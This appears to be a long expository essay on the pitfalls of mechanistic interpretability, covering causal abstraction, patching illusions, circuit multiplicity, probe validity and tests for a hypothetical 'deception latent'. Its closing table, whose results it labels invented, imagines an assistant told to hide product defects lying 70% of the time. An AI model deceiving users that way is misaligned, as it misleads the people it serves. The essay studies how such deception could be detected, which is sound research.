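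The example also shows that an average effect can be zero even when the ablated neurons are essential. Suppose researchers ablate $h_1$ and $h_2$ by setting both to zero, and the four rows of the table are equally common. The third row changes from no to yes and the fourth from yes to no, while the first two stay the same. The network still answers yes half the time, so someone who measured only that rate would conclude that these neurons don't matter, although half the answers changed. Their contribution depends on the second pair, so an explanation needs to describe how the parts are organised as well as the parts themselves.

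Networks that learn this task are less tidy. In earlier experiments on such a network, Geiger's group found no sets of neurons that correspond to $B_1$ and $B_2$. They did find a match after rotating a hidden layer's activation space, which means using directions instead of neurons. Researchers who allow such changes of coordinates have to decide which ones are acceptable.

### Two causal models of one system

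Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of variables a translation. In their example, the same system acquires a different causal structure. Keep the inputs and the output, and replace $B_1$ and $B_2$ with

$$D_1 = B_1, \qquad D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

No information is lost, because $\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$ recovers $B_2$. But $D_2$ already equals the answer, so the new causal model computes $D_2$ directly from all four inputs and copies it to $C$, while $D_1$ has no effect on anything.

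The two models seem to conflict on whether the answer depends on the first pair's matching. Changing $B_1$ in the original model changes the answer, but changing $D_1$ in the new model doesn't, even though $D_1$ and $B_1$ always have the same value. The results differ because the first intervention holds $B_2$ fixed and the second holds $D_2$ fixed. It is impossible to hold both fixed while changing $B_1$.

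Researchers can still reproduce the original intervention in the new model, but to set $B_1$ to 1 they have to both fix $D_1$ at 1 and replace the function for $D_2$ with $\mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)$. The two models then predict the same outcome for every counterfactual change to $B_1$.

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. What counts as implementation therefore depends on which translations are allowed. They are willing to allow every translation, and so accept that a system built like the second model implements the first. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it, and they judge an explanation largely by how well it generalises.

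Their example is a child who has done the task with shapes and faces. If she uses the first algorithm, she has a separate step that compares the second pair, and she should be able to apply it to arrows once she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she instead has one large function from four particular inputs to an answer, there is little reason to expect her to succeed with arrows. If she fails with them, her internal variable represents at most sameness within a limited domain.

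Researchers can run similar tests on language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear translations to find causal variables in models. The presence of these variables helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Generalisation is a sensible standard because researchers want to know what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried. It also lets them test competing claims about the right variables by checking predictions. However, it gives a reason to prefer one explanation over another only where their predictions differ. The choice also depends on which new cases are tested, so an explanation that works well for currencies might fail for units of weight.

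### When any algorithm fits any network

Allowing every translation raises an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure, including what would happen under other conditions. Causal abstraction seems to meet this requirement.

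Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't remove the problem. If researchers may use any reversible map from activations to new coordinates, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given a few further assumptions. The interventions in question swap in values that arise on other inputs. The assumptions are that:

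- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions suggest how the trick works. Because every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variables in some of the new coordinates. After researchers swap those coordinates between two runs, the reverse map has to turn the result back into an activation. For any answer the algorithm requires, some activation leads the network to give it, so the reverse map can be built to produce that activation. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than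 a distinct activation for each input.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used distributed alignment search to train them so that swapping coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps (rotations and reflections), and non-linear maps made of reversible neural networks.

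For a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in all layers. The variables therefore seemed easier to find early in the network only when the maps were linear. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

In the second task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Interpretability researchers call this indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

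Only the two larger models learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Simpler non-linear maps reached that level only later. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

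Not every alignment was easy to learn. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object to an inner variable, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the required interventions are strikingly difficult to find. This fits that algorithm but not the others, for which the non-linear maps worked almost perfectly.

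A more important limit is that the learned maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from training. A correct account of how a model identifies the recipient should work for any name, so the maps had probably learned particular names. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or that it generalises.

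Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network represents in other ways, but lifting the restriction makes success almost meaningless. They suggest linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant variables are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. The same trade-off arose with probes, and they point out that researchers never settled it.

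It makes sense to start with linear maps because attention components and MLPs multiply their input by a matrix before they do anything else with it (apart from rescaling), so a linear feature is directly available to them. Geiger and colleagues add that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. They use a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its magnitude to store where, so symbols at different positions can share one line. Searches restricted to linear maps would probably miss a similar arrangement in a language model.

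This problem affects the claim about the deception direction much less than claims about complicated alignments, because a map that uses only a single direction can do little of the computation itself. But even a restricted class of explanations can contain many that work.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every possible circuit. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

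There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b), \qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

The two formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ. With $a = b = 1$, both steps of the first formula, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", are true, while both steps of the second are false. Evidence about the inside of the network could therefore distinguish between them.

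Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical steps, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found that both fitted, with a total of 159 ways to locate them in the activations, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

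The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

XOR may do little to constrain an explanation because it has only four possible inputs. The same experiments give this some support, since when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its activations, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. But it is also far larger, which may leave more, and nobody knows which effect dominates. Méloux and colleagues also tested a bigger network that distinguishes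 handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The numbers also combine different kinds of disagreement. Some circuits may be real alternatives in the network, like the two components that each copied the input in an earlier example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. Researchers can address overdetermination with more targeted interventions and underspecification by restricting the explanations they will accept.

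Simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron. They suggest requiring more of a circuit than that it works in isolation, for example a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They also think it reasonable to stop requiring a unique explanation if the explanation will only be used to predict and control the model.

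### An effect through a dormant pathway

The circuits in these experiments can at least perform the task, whereas in the patching illusion the pathway that produces the expected result normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how the illusion arises.

Patching from input $A$ into input $B$ along a direction $v$ replaces $B$'s projection on $v$ with $A$'s:

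$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Suppose a site has two coordinates. The first is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and the second is always 0. Later layers depend only on the second coordinate, so the information about deception at this site never affects the model's output.

Now let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A deceptive text has the activation $x_A = (1, 0)$, with projection 0.71. An honest text has $x_B = (-1, 0)$, with projection −0.71. Patching from the deceptive text into the honest one gives

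$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. If the model outputs "deceptive" when that coordinate is high, the patch will seem to have transferred the deception from one text to the other.

The direction $v$ passes every test the imagined researchers have used. It separates deceptive from honest texts perfectly, and setting the activation along it to a value from a real text changes the answer as expected. It passes because it combines two directions. One carries information about deception but is disconnected from the output, while the other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with deception. Patching along $v$ uses the variation in the first to change the activation along the second.

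The patched projection has a value that occurs on real text, but the patched activation, $(0, 1)$, never occurs on any text. Replacing the whole activation instead turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. Patching only the projection therefore makes the property seem to affect the answer, even though it has no effect when the whole activation is replaced.

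Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model doing indirect object identification. Distributed alignment search returned a direction in an MLP's hidden neurons that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work on the circuit had concluded that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs because the hidden layer is wider than the output. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and feeds 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later.

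Researchers had noticed that editing a layer's weights could change a fact the model recalls even when the fact didn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, and that such an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

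They still accept patching in some cases. In the same model, they found a direction for the same position information that passed further checks of its role in the circuit. They also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than an MLP's hidden layer. The imagined latent comes from the residual stream, so by their argument it is less at risk, though the illusion is still possible.

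In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, so researchers looking for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues add that an explanation found by distributed alignment search can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model.

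The two-coordinate example gives some support to the first objection. The second coordinate equals

$$\frac{v \cdot x - w \cdot x}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

One could therefore say that the model uses both $v$ and $w$ to represent deception, and that their effects cancel on every ordinary text. Patching along $v$ would then reveal a real cause that $w$ normally masks. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they consider it implausible that a model would contain such cancelling pairs in every MLP between two communicating components.

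The defence based on usefulness relies only on instrumental adequacy, the weaker standard described earlier. Patching along $v$ controls the output, but that doesn't mean deception at this site influences the model's answer on ordinary texts, and in the example it never does.

### Ablations that later layers undo

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, because backup mechanisms in later layers can compensate for the ablated component. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating one component activated later ones that are usually dormant.

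A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let a component produce the value $a$, and let a later one add whatever is missing:

$$y = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

On ordinary text, $a$ is 1, so the later component contributes 0 and the output is 1. When researchers ablate the first component, $a$ becomes 0 and the later component contributes 1, so the output is still 1 even though the first component produced all of it before the ablation. If researchers also hold the later component at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which reveals the first component's contribution.

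A backup is different from two pathways that are both active all along. Philosophers of causation discuss a similar contrast. If two assassins shoot at once and either bullet would have been fatal, the death has two sufficient causes. If the second assassin waits and would shoot only if the first missed, the first caused the death. In both cases the victim would have died without the first shot, so we cannot tell the cases apart by checking only whether the outcome would have changed.

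Conclusions about the deception direction from an ablation or a patch therefore depend on the assumption that the intervention activated no pathway that is dormant on ordinary prompts.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (May 2026) address assumptions of this kind in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They argue that "validation is not identification", meaning that a good score on a test is not enough to support a causal claim. Economists who claim that one thing causes another have to name their identification strategy, which is the reasoning and assumptions that get them from the data to the cause. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

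They give examples for four common methods:

| Method | Typical result | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The effect didn't pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| SAE steering | Activating a latent changes behaviour | The SAE recovered the model's own units, and they are indivisible |
| Causal abstraction | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real correspondence and didn't create one |
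| Probing with ablation | Removing the property changes behaviour | The ablation removed all of the property, which was stored in one place |

To see how often papers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known interpretability papers in detail. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted a core assumption, though three checked how sensitive their results were. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the score and the claim separate. Both were about the failures of interpretability methods, and one was by Makelov and colleagues.

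A second audit covered 30 papers. Two people coded them independently, using only titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a dedicated section in any paper. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 substituted validation for identification. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on SAEs did this, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suspect that the debate about illusions has made researchers who use patching more careful. In a third check, one of the authors coded 20 of the 30 papers and found that 16 made the substitution and none had a dedicated section.

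These figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In the second audit, the coders agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance about whether a paper disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). More importantly, an abstract rarely mentions a section on assumptions even when the paper has one, so finding no mention in 30 abstracts is weak evidence that the papers lack one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they audited only the most visible reporting and that their exact counts depend on the coding rules.

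Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, because Makelov and colleagues' example shows that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Anyone who infers a mechanism from a successful patch is assuming that this didn't happen. Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether they make a causal claim, name their strategy, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress-test the core ones, and explain what would change if they failed. For the deception direction, the list would include the assumptions that patching activates no dormant pathway and that the measured answers reflect deception.

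Lin and Liu say their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, in reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need such formalities. They are more concerned that authors would copy standard paragraphs without thinking, so they ask reviewers to look for assumptions that some result could refute. Later researchers could use a list of assumptions to decide which experiment to run next, even though listing the assumptions wouldn't make them true.

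### Whether there is a true algorithm

A realist about mechanisms can accept all these results and still hold that a network implements one particular algorithm. The 85 circuits might show only that the tests were too weak to identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says this view is compatible with its argument, but adds that a realist who wants to discover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

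This answer works well for circuits that make different predictions, because further interventions can separate them, as they did for the two components that each copied the input. It works less well for translations, because no further experiment can separate two descriptions if every result translates from one into the other. The model with $B_1$ and $B_2$ and the model with $D_1$ and $D_2$ describe the same states, and each can reproduce the other's interventions. Méloux and colleagues compare explanations of networks to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

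The realist then has to say what makes one set of variables the network's own. In the hand-built network, the realist can point to the neurons, because separate neurons compute whether each pair matches. The residual stream has no such privileged axes. A realist can note that later components respond to the residual stream through linear maps, which would exclude the more contrived translations. But many linear changes of coordinates remain, and a realist needs a reason to call one of them the true one beyond its success in controlling the output.

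## Tests that separate the rival claims

If rival claims about a latent all predict that it can be used to control the output, successful control is weak evidence for any one of them. As with the no-miracles argument, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the latent would pass the test if a rival claim were true.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose researchers give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the latent stands for deception. The other 0.8 covers its rivals, for example that it stands for persuasion or for tense conversations. They check whether the latent is active on new passages about lies. It would pass 90% of the time if the claim were true, but also 60% of the time if a rival were true, because many passages about lies involve persuasion or tension. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of the claim only to

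$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

Now suppose they had started with a harder check. The latent must be active when somebody misleads others with true statements, and inactive on honest sales pitches and honest quarrels. It would pass 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if a rival were true. A pass then raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

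The ratio of the two pass rates is 1.5 for the first check and 8 for the second, so it takes six independent passes on the first check to outweigh one on the second. Passes on similar texts aren't independent, since a latent for persuasion that responds to one set of lies will probably respond to the next.

Failing either check would leave the claim about equally unlikely, with a probability of 0.06 after the first and 0.05 after the second. The easy check is therefore still worth running as a way to refute the claim.

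The 60% and 10% are averages over all the rivals, but a check may rule out some, such as persuasion, without ruling out others, such as fiction.

Much current practice relies on checks of the first kind. *From Stories to Features* (2026), for example, validates its concept vectors by checking that probing finds at least one natural example of each concept in large samples of real text, and that steering makes the model express the concept more. A vector for a close correlate of the concept could pass both checks.

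### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure traits such as honesty and intelligence. They call such a trait a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that we can't measure directly, the way we can measure height.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure of a construct needs both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring the same construct give similar results. Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't correlate too strongly with measures of other constructs.

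One of their examples is a test of social intelligence that lacked discriminant validity. Its sense of humour part correlated at only 0.30 and 0.31 with two of its other parts, but at 0.48 with the comprehension part of a mental alertness test. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Two measures can also agree because they share a method. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Perhaps the children gave classmates they liked high ratings for everything.

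Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several constructs by several methods and comparing all the correlations. To test the deception latent, researchers could also find a persuasion latent and train a probe for each property on labelled texts from another source. The deception latent should then correlate more strongly with the deception probe than with the persuasion probe or the persuasion latent. The comparison with the persuasion latent matters because the two latents might correlate only because they come from the same SAE.

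Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and distinguish it from validity. Retraining an SAE from another seed mainly tests reliability. An unreliable latent is a poor candidate for the model's own unit, but a reliable latent could still have the wrong label every time.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applied this reasoning to probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each experiment had a target property and a nuisance, another property that may be correlated with the target. In one, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. Klein trained 70 standard probes for each experiment and model, varying the layer and fitting method.

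Klein tested discriminant validity with edits that changed only the nuisance, such as a rewritten sentence about the food in an otherwise identical review. Klein measured how far each edit moved the probe's score, as a share of the gap between the two target classes. Zero is ideal, and 1 means the edit moved the score as much as a change in the target would.

For the results below, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. The probes in each row were all statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one for Qwen.

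| Target | Nuisance | Shift caused by changing only the nuisance |
|---|---|---:|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 |

Replacing neutral words with synonyms changed the scores much less, by a median of 0.01 to 0.06. Higher accuracy also did not reliably indicate a better probe. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the experiments.

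First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, where 66% of negative and 68% of positive ones contain it. The probes relied on it only because Klein had chosen training texts in which the two were correlated. When Klein trained probes on texts without the correlation, the effect mostly disappeared.

When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the score of every highly accurate probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as it should. Researchers who collected only this convergent evidence would have accepted all of these probes, including those that also tracked the food.

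Klein's partial remedy is to choose probes by their accuracy on texts where the target and nuisance disagree. For the restaurant reviews and Qwen, this lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54. When the candidates also included probes with the nuisance's direction removed, the shift fell to 0.34, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The exact figures for restaurants are uncertain because they depend on the 41% of edits that two language models both classified as changing only the opinion of the food. Klein did not test SAE latents. Each test covers only a nuisance that someone has already named, so Klein describes passing as necessary evidence, not as proof that a probe measures its target.

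### Experiments where the truth is known

Researchers can also test their methods on texts whose properties they control. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar, so that each sentence had a known value for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

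A typical active, present-tense sentence about science with positive sentiment is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." The full training set had 382,884 sentences, and the test set had 1,007. By choosing which sentences to include, the researchers could set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere up to 1.0. They then trained probes and several SAE designs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

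The first test measured how strongly the best latent for each concept correlated with that concept. Supervised probes did best, but their scores began to fall once the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences exceeded 0.5. The sparse shift autoencoder's score held steady until that correlation reached 1.0, where no training example could separate the two concepts.

Most latents responded to only one concept, though each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a probe brought diminishing returns only after it had at least ten. Judged by these correlations, the latents had good discriminant validity.

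Steering gave a different result. Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the most influence on each value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The target value became more probable, as expected, but so did values of unrelated concepts.

They define a latent's selectivity as the size of its effect on the target value divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other concepts:

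$$S = \frac{\text{effect on the target}}{\text{sum of the effects on values of other concepts}}$$

Even when the correlation in the training sentences was only 0.1, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.33 across the three designs summarized. For a latent that targets positive sentiment, there are eight values of other concepts, so a score of 0.25 means that steering changed each of them, on average, half as much as it changed the target. Some latents scored much higher, near or above 1.

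Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. This doesn't show that the latents are independent, in the sense that each affects only its own concept. Suppose steering one latent adds 2 to the score for positive sentiment and 1 to the score for science, and steering another adds 0.5 and 2. Steering both could add exactly 2.5 and 3, even though each latent changes both scores.

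The main steering results come from activations far above the natural range, so they don't show how selective the latents are at ordinary strengths. The experiment also tested only four concepts, using sentences much simpler than ordinary text. More fundamentally, it has known labels only for the sentences. Pythia and Gemma are ordinary pretrained models, and nobody knows which units they use to represent tense or sentiment.

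Artificial activations solve this last problem because they don't come from a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced the benchmark that Korznikov and colleagues used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of SAE, based on matching pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between directions, without learning the true ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same benchmark, with 16,384 true directions, to check whether common quality scores rise when an SAE recovers more of those directions.

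A failure in such an experiment proves that the method can fail in that way. This gives researchers a reason to check for the same failure in large models, but it doesn't show how common the failure is there. Large models have many more concepts, and their activations may be less crowded or structured differently, so the failure could be more or less common.

Success on artificial data transfers less well to real models than failure does, because artificial data usually satisfy the method's assumptions. If researchers generate activations by adding up sparse directions, an SAE that recovers those directions has worked under ideal conditions. The test is still useful because a method that fails under those conditions is hard to trust elsewhere.

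Because the directions are known, these experiments could also measure how often correct and incorrect latents pass a test, the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. Using the same rates for a chat model assumes that its correct and incorrect latents pass as often as the artificial ones do, which nobody has shown.

### Five principles for inferring mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for inferring a mechanism from an observation. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have repeatedly found an interesting unit and then had to work out what it explained.

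1. **Treat the explanatory object as a hypothesis.** In the prefrontal cortex, the activity of a population still carries information about a task after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would miss this. Likewise, finding a latent does not show that the model's computation is organised by latents.
2. **Distinguish represented information from used information.** The category of an object is decodable from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.
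3. **Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.** Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but after permanent damage to the region they recover it. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits, so its effect overstated what the region itself contributes.
4. **Distinguish roles from organisation.** Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each hemisphere shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity returned to normal. When they silenced both, it didn't return before the end of the waiting period. The two sides therefore back each other up, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.
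5. **Search for what stays the same, then reconsider the object.** Across training and model size, a circuit's algorithm can persist while different components carry it out. In that case the algorithm is a better object of explanation than the components.

Principle zero, which applies to all of these, is that every inference depends on how researchers measured the system. For example, the result of a patching experiment can change with how they alter the input and which metric they choose.

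Hu and colleagues don't intend the principles as a checklist to complete in order. A study may address only some of them, and its results may lead researchers to revisit the first. For the deception latent, for example, evidence about organisation could show that the right object was a subspace all along.

The principles show which question a result leaves open, but not how strong a result must be to answer it. They also do little to check labels. A latent for persuasion could be used by later layers, have a definite role, and recur across models, yet still be mislabeled "deception". Catching that error requires discriminant tests, so the two approaches complement each other.

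### Double dissociation and fixed predictions

The third principle calls for interventions that can distinguish between accounts of what a component does, and a double dissociation is one way to design them. Suppose ablating the deception latent lowers a model's accuracy on questions about deception from 88% to 61%, but its accuracy on questions about persuasion only from 85% to 83%. The latent may be specific to deception, or questions about deception may be more fragile, so that any damage to the model would affect them first.

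A second ablation can rule this out. If ablating a persuasion latent has the opposite effect, making the persuasion questions much harder and barely affecting the deception questions, fragility can't explain both results. The two latents may still share other parts of the model, so the result supports a difference in their roles but not complete separation.

A latent may also pass a test by chance because researchers searched through so many, which is also how a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to find the best latent for a concept among the 131,072 in one SAE. If each unrelated latent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a test, about 131 would pass.

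The benchmark guards against this by fixing its test texts before the search and using them only afterwards. The texts include close contrasts as well as clear examples. For the concept of Portuguese text, one close contrast is English text about Portuguese.

Choices about the analysis can matter as much as the choice of latent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared conclusions about which part of a model produced a behaviour across many defensible analyses. Each conclusion consisted of a band of layers (early, middle or late) and a size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Pairs of analyses gave different conclusions 73% of the time, far above the 20% limit set in advance.

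Some of those disagreements were only about size, but 47.9% of the analyses pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. Two analyses drawn at random would therefore point to different groups of layers about 57% of the time. Researchers who could choose an analysis after seeing the results could support almost any answer, so they should commit to one analysis beforehand or report how the conclusion varies across them.

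Fixing everything in advance is impractical in exploratory work, where one result suggests the next experiment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical estimates that remain valid when researchers choose inputs and interventions as they go. A simpler precaution is to explore on one set of texts and test the resulting predictions once on another.

### The deception latent in full

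The table applies these tests to the deception latent. **Every result in the last column is invented.**

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it | Rival excluded by a pass | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent stands for deception | Close contrast cases | It is inactive on misleading truths, or active on honest pitches, fiction or sincere mistakes | It stands for lies, persuasion, fiction or falsehood | Active on 90% of lies, 81% of misleading truths and at most 8% of each honest group, but also on 38% of false accusations |
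| The finding doesn't depend on the SAE | Agreement with probes trained on other texts | It agrees as well with a persuasion probe as with a deception probe | The SAE produced the pattern | Correlation of 0.72 with the deception probe, 0.24 with the persuasion probe and 0.31 with the persuasion latent |
| The latent is a stable unit | Retraining with new seeds and larger dictionaries | Retrained SAEs have no close match | It is an accident of one training run or dictionary size | Close match in 18 of 20 SAEs of the same size, but three narrower latents in its place in larger SAEs |
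| It depends on what the model learned | Random-network controls, on lies without telltale words | The best latent from a randomised copy does equally well | The text or the architecture is enough to produce it | Better than the best latent from each of 19 randomised copies ($\hat{p} = 0.05$) |
| The model uses it to understand stories | Patching between matched stories at ordinary strength, with side effects measured | Random changes do as much, or unrelated answers change as often | The effect is general damage or needs unnatural activations | Changes 62% of answers about false beliefs, against 4% for random changes; changes 2% of unrelated answers |
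| Its role is specific | Double dissociation from the persuasion latent | Either ablation harms both kinds of answer | One task is merely more fragile | Deception ablation: deception answers 88% to 61%, persuasion answers 85% to 83%. Persuasion ablation: 88% to 86% and 85% to 57% |
| The model reuses it | Recombination of people and situations | Patching works only in familiar combinations | It encodes particular scenes | Changes 58% of answers in new combinations |
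| It is part of the mechanism of the assistant's own lies | Ablation while the assistant is lying | Lies continue at the same rate | Steering created a pathway that ordinary lies don't use | Under instructions to hide defects, the assistant lies 70% of the time before ablation and 69% after |
| The results don't come from the search | Predictions fixed in advance and tested on new texts | Most predictions fail | The researchers selected a lucky latent or analysis | 9 of 12 predictions hold |

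The three failed predictions are the most informative part of these invented results. They were that the latent would be inactive on false accusations, that larger SAEs would contain a close match, and that ablation would reduce the assistant's lies.

False accusations raise the disjunction problem again, because the latent may stand for "deception or the suspicion of it". The researchers thought of this rival claim only after seeing the failure, so they write 100 new passages in which somebody wrongly accuses an honest person, and apply Harding's test for misrepresentation. When the latent is active, the model usually concludes that the accused person lied. Reducing the latent's activation removes most of these mistakes, while random changes of the same size have little effect.

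Later layers therefore treat the activation as a sign of deception and not merely of suspicion, which supports the original label.

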